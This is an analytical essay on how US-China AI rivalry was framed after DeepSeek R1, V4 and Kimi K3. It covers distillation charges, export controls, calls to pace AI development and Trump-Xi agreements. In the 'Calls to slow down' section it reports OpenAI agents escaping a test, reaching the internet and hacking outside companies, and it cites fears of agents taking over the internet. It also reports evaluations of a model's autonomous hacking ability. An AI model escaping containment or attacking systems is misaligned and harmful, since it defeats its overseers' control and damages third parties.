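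These labels describe the dominant view in each body of text and leave out disagreement within it. The American government was divided over chips, and an administration that allowed H200 sales to China cannot have regarded every chip as a leak. The split between official and popular opinion in China is more credible because other researchers have also found one. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, compared *People's Daily* with Zhihu from 2011 to 2022 and found that both became more hostile to the United States but criticized it in different ways.

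Liu and Widder go further and say that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is not simply a fact. The Zhihu engineers do seem to have seen through some of the official story, but the Reddit users who talked about Nvidia's shares may have done so only because they owned some. People can care about something other than the race without having rejected it, and enthusiasts on either site are a poor sample of the two countries' 1.7 billion people.

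A larger study of Reddit shows how specific the concerns of such forums are. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, covers 7,400 posts and 39,249 comments from the forum r/deepseek between January and May 2025. A program that scores a text from −1 to +1 according to its words rated 47% of the posts positive and 24% negative, with similar figures for the comments. A second program sorted the comments into topics, the largest of which was open-source models. Others included how to use the chatbot, email registration, phones, comparisons with ChatGPT and censorship. None of the topics described in the paper is about a race between nations, although "China" was among the most common words.

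They also mapped who replied to whom. Most of the resulting networks were tiny, often one person asking a question and one or two others answering. People who discussed censorship seldom joined the technical conversations. Positive and negative comments appeared in the same threads, so the forum had not split into camps that talked only among themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied one forum over five months and that their software has trouble with sarcasm and often counted jokes as negative. Readers also cannot tell from a positive score what a person was positive about, since a comment praising DeepSeek by insulting ChatGPT could be scored as positive or negative. The greatest limitation is that people join r/deepseek because DeepSeek interests them. The study is good evidence that users treated R1 mainly as a tool, but that is to be expected in a forum for users.

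### Does talk of a race prove itself?

Liu and Widder's most ambitious claim is that the race partly creates its own evidence. Officials say there is a race to justify spending and controls. The resulting data centers and chip bans then serve as proof of the race, which justifies more spending and controls. They call this process, in which talk and hardware keep shaping each other, "discursive-material articulation". Their example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made because of American controls. A Chinese company did well with it, and American officials cited the company's success as a reason for more controls.

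This could well be true of the House committee. But other people used the same success to argue that the controls had failed and should be lifted, and the administration did not mention DeepSeek when it restricted the H20. The later decision to sell H200s is even harder to explain this way, because a cycle in which each control justifies the next should not have led to a relaxation within a year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

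Liu and Widder's claim about data centers has a different weakness. They write that people fund data centers because they believe in ever more computing, and that the data centers are then treated as evidence for that belief. But a data center shows only that somebody was willing to pay for it. Engineers can test separately whether more computing makes better models by training models.

Testing the cycle as a whole would take more than a comparison of texts. Suppose that each unit of race talk leads to *a* units of new measures, and each unit of measures to *b* units of further talk. If *ab* is less than 1, a shock such as R1 eventually produces 1/(1 − *ab*) times as much talk as it first set off, and then the effect dies away. If *ab* is 0.5, for example, the cycle doubles the initial talk. The race keeps itself going without any new Chinese success only if *ab* is 1 or more, and only then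 would "who is winning?" be a meaningless question.

A researcher could estimate these numbers, at least roughly, by dating official statements and measures and checking three things:

1. Did the measures go beyond what the government had already planned?
2. Did later speakers cite the measures themselves as proof of a race, or did they cite something independent, such as a model's test scores?
3. Did talk of a race persist in months when no major Chinese model came out?

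Liu and Widder observe that each major Chinese release since R1 has revived the question of who is winning. They present this as the race narrative outlasting R1, but a simpler explanation fits at least as well, which is that people talk about a race when a competitor does something impressive.

### Celebration in China

Xinhua celebrated R1 in February 2025 with the phrase *héng kōng chū shì*, which Liu and Widder translate as an "arrival out of nowhere", and claimed that China now led and America followed. This claim was as exaggerated as anything American alarmists said, since R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Chinese academics noticed the difference in mood between the two countries. The philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), wrote that DeepSeek had introduced the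 Chinese people to AI on an unprecedented scale, while frightening American companies and capital markets.

Chinese state media later disagreed about whether to accept the American comparison. *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), an article in the nationalist newspaper Global Times, said on 29 June 2026 that the phrase "DeepSeek moment" follows the logic of "Sputnik moment", because each describes a sudden challenge to America's confidence in its lead. The article welcomed the prospect of more such moments. Two weeks later, People's Daily Online, which had republished that article, ran *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), which condemned the Sputnik label as the product of a "Cold War mentality" and traced the DeepSeek moment instead to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit.

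The second article is not very convincing about DeepSeek. Some of the remarks by Xi Jinping that it presents as the "essence of the DeepSeek ethos" date from 2022 and 2023, before R1 was released. It says Chinese innovation does not aim to outcompete rival powers, but it opens by praising hypersonic systems, whose best-known use is in missiles. The article makes more sense as diplomacy, because Beijing has good reason to want foreigners to drop the Sputnik comparison. The comparison flatters China, but it also gives Americans a reason to restrict chip sales.

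A more serious Chinese criticism came from the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential magazine among the country's liberal intellectuals. In an essay translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, they argue that right-wing investors in Silicon Valley play up the rivalry with China to secure export controls and domestic deregulation, and they cite OpenAI's submission to the White House. The requests that American companies made in early 2025 lend this some support, although Nvidia, the richest of them, lobbied against the controls. Jeffrey Ding, who publishes ChinAI, finds some of the essay's comparisons too crude. For example, the editors attribute DeepSeek's concern for society to socialism, but a hedge fund financed the company.

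*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the strong version of the race story is "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". Xinhua's claim that China had taken the lead is hard to reconcile with that view. The main thing missing from Chinese state media's coverage of DeepSeek was fear, which is natural given that a Chinese company had just done well.

Ordinary Chinese internet users had other worries about AI. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, studied 20,037 posts on the social network Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users complained, often angrily or satirically, about misinformation, plagiarism and who deserves credit for creative work. These complaints would be familiar to Americans, but the study period ends just as R1 came out, so it captures little of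 the reaction to the model. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, researchers asked people "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of a different kind of regulation, and some may have hesitated to disagree with their government. Still, these findings don't suggest that either public wanted its country to race without rules.

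### Whose alarm came first

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success had already alarmed Chinese leaders, because China seemed to be losing ground to America and a chatbot that could talk about anything threatened the Communist Party's control of ideas. Beijing responded with rules for generative AI and a push to develop its own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed Washington. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's progress as a threat and responds in ways that make the other feel less safe.

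Chinese officials feared for the survival of their political system, a referent object in the full sense of securitization theory, while most American speakers feared for their country's lead. The alarm in Beijing led to more AI regulation, though it was softer than officials had first proposed. In Washington, people cited DeepSeek mainly as a reason for less regulation.

Zeng is right that the alarm over DeepSeek was a response to an earlier one in China over ChatGPT, but both countries had been alarmed before that. The United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it was already treating Chinese AI as a security problem. Chinese leaders had been worried about American AI since Google DeepMind's victories at Go.

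## Kimi K3 and the distillation charges of 2026: the claim made again

Americans had two good occasions in 2026 to repeat the alarm of January 2025. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. V4 frightened hardly anyone, but K3 caused a scare. By then, however, the White House was already accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and many employees of American AI companies wanted their own industry to slow down.

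### DeepSeek V4

In one respect V4 should have worried Washington more than R1 did, because DeepSeek had adapted it to Chinese chips. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* (2026) reports that Huawei announced full support for V4 across its Ascend range. American export controls can achieve less as Chinese models run better on Chinese chips. Yet Nvidia closed that day with a market value of $5 trillion, and Fortune (2026) reported that V4 had so far had the most effect on the shares of other Chinese companies.

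DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI estimated an eight-month gap using different tests, some of them unpublished. V4 came close to GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on mathematics and science questions. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on translating software between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles.

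CAISI also combines the results into a single score, in which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

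### The reception of Kimi K3

K3 came closer to the American models. Tolomia (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and that Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. K3 beat both in blind tests of building the visible parts of websites, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that some people in Silicon Valley feared the gap was now weeks rather than months.

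The gap was much wider in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. That was enough for the two institutes to conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

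Commentators now mostly compared the event with R1, not Sputnik. The Associated Press called K3 a "DeepSeek moment" for the American chatbots in the headline of O'Brien (2026), *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, and analysts used the phrase in The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). This is a milder comparison, since investors who bought Nvidia shares the day after the January 2025 shock had done very well.

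Share prices fell on 17 July, but in a different pattern from January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 1.2% in the early afternoon, hardly more than the Nasdaq 100, which was down 1.0%. In January 2025 Nvidia had fallen 17% while the broad market fell 1.5%. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7%, but chip shares were already falling before K3 came out. The worst losses were at Moonshot's competitors and their investors. The Chinese developer Z.ai fell almost 30%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Meta, whose shares had risen after R1, fell more than 2.4%.

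Investors seem to have worried less this time about whether anyone would need chips than about who would sell AI. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Steve Hou of the data firm Silicon Data said that capable open models would put pressure on the leading laboratories' prices. According to The Standard, K3 cost about $2.30 per million tokens, more than Alibaba's best model at $1.40 and Z.ai's at $0.90.

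### What officials considered doing about Chinese models

David Sacks had given up his official title as Trump's AI czar but now co-chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He wrote that K3's results were "concerning" and that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal approval of new models. He added, "This is how you lose the AI race." He had drawn the same lesson from R1 when he used it to defend the repeal of Biden's order. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, has a stronger warning in its headline than in its text, which says only that Beijing was closing the gap quickly.

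Other officials wanted to restrict the models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that the administration had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.
- It also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
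- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies.
- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who wanted to protect innovation blocked all four plans. K3 helped revive the idea, as did fears about cyberattacks and the departure of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions. The plans therefore predated K3, just as many American plans had predated R1. Notebookcheck reported in late July that the government had still issued no order, regulation or ban.

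Outside government, Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed testing all models, American and Chinese, for dangers such as help with bioweapons, and keeping any that failed off the market. This rule would be hard to apply to K3, since Moonshot planned to let anyone download its weights from 27 July. It could still bind American companies that host the model. American industry mostly opposed restrictions on open models, and its joint letter on the subject did not mention China, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

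### From catching up to copying

The accusation of copying, like the Sputnik comparison, dates from January 2025. On 28 January, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, or trained its own model on their outputs. OpenAI said it had seen signs of this, which would have broken its terms of use. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published the evidence. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers in V3's initial training, although some had probably come in with ordinary web pages.

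In June 2025 a speaker at a House hearing treated the accusation as established and called DeepSeek "a weapon for authoritarian control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could easily have looked like a busy customer's.

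The White House took up the charge on 23 April. In a memo to federal agencies, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The next day, as DeepSeek released V4, the State Department cabled its posts around the world. Satter (2026), who saw the cable for Reuters, reports that the department told diplomats to warn foreign governments about distilled models and that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

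The cable's argument differs from the one Americans heard in January 2025. It says that distilled models seem to match the originals on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost but do not reproduce their full performance. V4 fits this description, since it did better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. But a company that picks flattering tests, or trains for them, would get the same pattern without copying anybody. And if the copies are much worse than the originals, they are less of a threat to American leadership. The cable therefore adds that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models. DeepSeek's models do have weak safeguards, but a developer who copies only useful answers may leave out the refusals without intending to.

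After K3, Kratsios made the accusation specific. He wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Fable and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also praised "legitimate" distillation, which companies use to make small, cheap models from large ones. He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Distinguishing legitimate distillation from covert copying let the administration threaten Moonshot and still support open models, which would have been awkward if it had raised a general alarm about good Chinese models. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more careful and said it was too early to tell whether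 recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the advisory, DeepSeek had run distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. The companies sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some asked a model to explain how it had reached an answer it had already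 given, to obtain the reasoning that American companies hide.

The agencies also criticized the $5.6 million figure for training V3, the most famous number of January 2025, writing that it left out the data DeepSeek got by distillation. That may well be true, but DeepSeek had already said the figure left out research on data. The missing sum may also be small. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong American model, the exchanges from all the companies involved would have cost about $480,000 in total. A copier saves much more by not having to spend what American companies spent on making models that could give such answers.

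Distillation plausibly helped the six companies. DeepSeek had turned versions of Llama and Qwen into reasoning models by training them on about 800,000 examples from R1, so a few million good exchanges could clearly improve a model a great deal. The claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work is less plausible. V3 was cheap mainly because of its efficient design and engineering, which nobody can copy from a chatbot's answers, and R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and reward.

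The published details aren't always consistent either. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and another model, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it can have helped only with later versions. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a considerably weaker claim than OpenAI's in March 2025 that DeepSeek was state-controlled.

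One of their recommendations is that AI companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. As The Next Web points out, an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

American companies were in a weak position to complain about copying while authors and publishers were suing them over the data used to train American models. The companies can reply that a model's answers differ from published books and that using fake accounts was deceptive whether or not the copying was legal, but this supports a complaint about fraud better than one about theft.

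### The Chinese reply and Xiao Qian's objection

China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China's fullest official answer, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), came on 27 July. The spokesperson said that the charges had no evidence or legal basis, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry both denied the copying and defended it as normal practice, which makes the denial a little less convincing.

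The spokesperson's best argument was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them. A short interval limits how much K3 could have copied from Fable, but it does not rule out copying from older models, and the agencies say Moonshot had been collecting answers for a year.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had objected on other grounds in April in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She writes that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status, which Washington has turned from a question of efficiency into one of national security. This, she argues, lets the large American companies decide which countries get advanced AI and on what terms, and poorer countries lose most because they cannot easily build their own. She warns that "excessive securitisation" could split the world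 into rival technological blocs, raise costs and slow innovation everywhere.

Her worry about gatekeepers is reasonable, and Sacks shared it. But she hardly discusses whether the accusations are true, and her argument depends on that more than she acknowledges. A company that closes fraudulent accounts is enforcing a contract, and it would do the same to an American customer. Her objection applies much better to sanctions, or to a ban on models that anyone can already download. The Chinese government also moved to put up barriers, proposing in October to limit exports of China's advanced models.

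### Calls to slow down

Five days after K3 came out, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the attack on Hugging Face, one of those companies, shook even Sam Altman. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a global pause. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

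The signatories answered the objection about China by not asking America to slow down alone. They wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress later proposed that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare such checks. This order is sensible because neither government has to trust the other until the checks exist, but it also means the letter offers no protection if the checks prove impossible.

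In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could provide that time without giving up America's lead.

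That last claim is hard to reconcile with the size of the lead. If America is eight months ahead and China keeps the same pace whatever America does, China draws level once America has lost eight months, whether by stopping for eight months or by working at half speed for sixteen. A delay of a year or two is longer than that. Amodei therefore needs either an agreement with Beijing or a longer lead, and he asks for both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), through talks with China and continued export controls. He still rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

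The charge of copying, if true, would help his case. A company that depends on American models to progress will slow down when they do, and it cannot easily overtake them. Officials who say that distillation is the core of Chinese AI, and also that China would race ahead during an American slowdown, need to explain how. Perhaps Chinese companies would use the time to catch up and then automate their own research, but that would take a lot of original work and computing.

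Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts the premise that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei does not say which abilities matter, or how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei has said elsewhere that AI could speed up its own development, which partly answers these objections but makes the question of control harder.

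### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks thought the companies were asking for rules that would suit them. In July he warned of "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He said the leading sellers of closed models wanted the government to remove their open competitors. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. According to Willison, Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

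The charge fits some proposals better than others. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's products while placing little burden on either company. Limits on how fast the strongest models improve would bind these two companies first, so the desire for profit explains those proposals less well, though a leading company may still gain from rules that slow everyone and so preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf proposes more outside regulation, the opposite of what Sacks wanted. By November Amodei was asking Congress for binding rules, and members of both houses were drafting their own.

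### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This extends Xi and Biden's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

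These agreements avoid the objection about China because neither side has to slow down. Neither country gives anything up by keeping a hotline, and generals in both presumably want to stay in charge. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global rules that could restrict AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the meeting.

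### Compared with January 2025

The two alarms differed in every part of the claim:

| | After R1, early 2025 | After V4 and K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main speakers | Investors, company heads, Schumer | Kratsios, Bessent, the security agencies; Sacks |
| Threat | America loses its lead | China steals American technology; for Sacks, America loses its lead |
| Audience | Congress, the White House, the public | Foreign governments, AI companies, officials who control sanctions |
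| Measures sought | Spending, chip controls, fewer rules | Sanctions, blacklisting, action against fake accounts; for Sacks, fewer rules |

Most of the speakers in 2025 could only ask the government to act, but in 2026 Bessent threatened to use powers that his own department held. By Floyd's test he was a securitizing actor, though his threat alone was not yet a change in behavior. Theft is also a smaller claim than national decline. It is a familiar trade complaint, and Washington already has laws and penalties for it that can be used without anyone believing that the country's survival is at stake.

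The November remote-access rule matches the charges against Moonshot better than any other measure, since it covers many chip sales to Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used banned chips. But the Megaspeed scandal explains the rule at least as well as those charges do.
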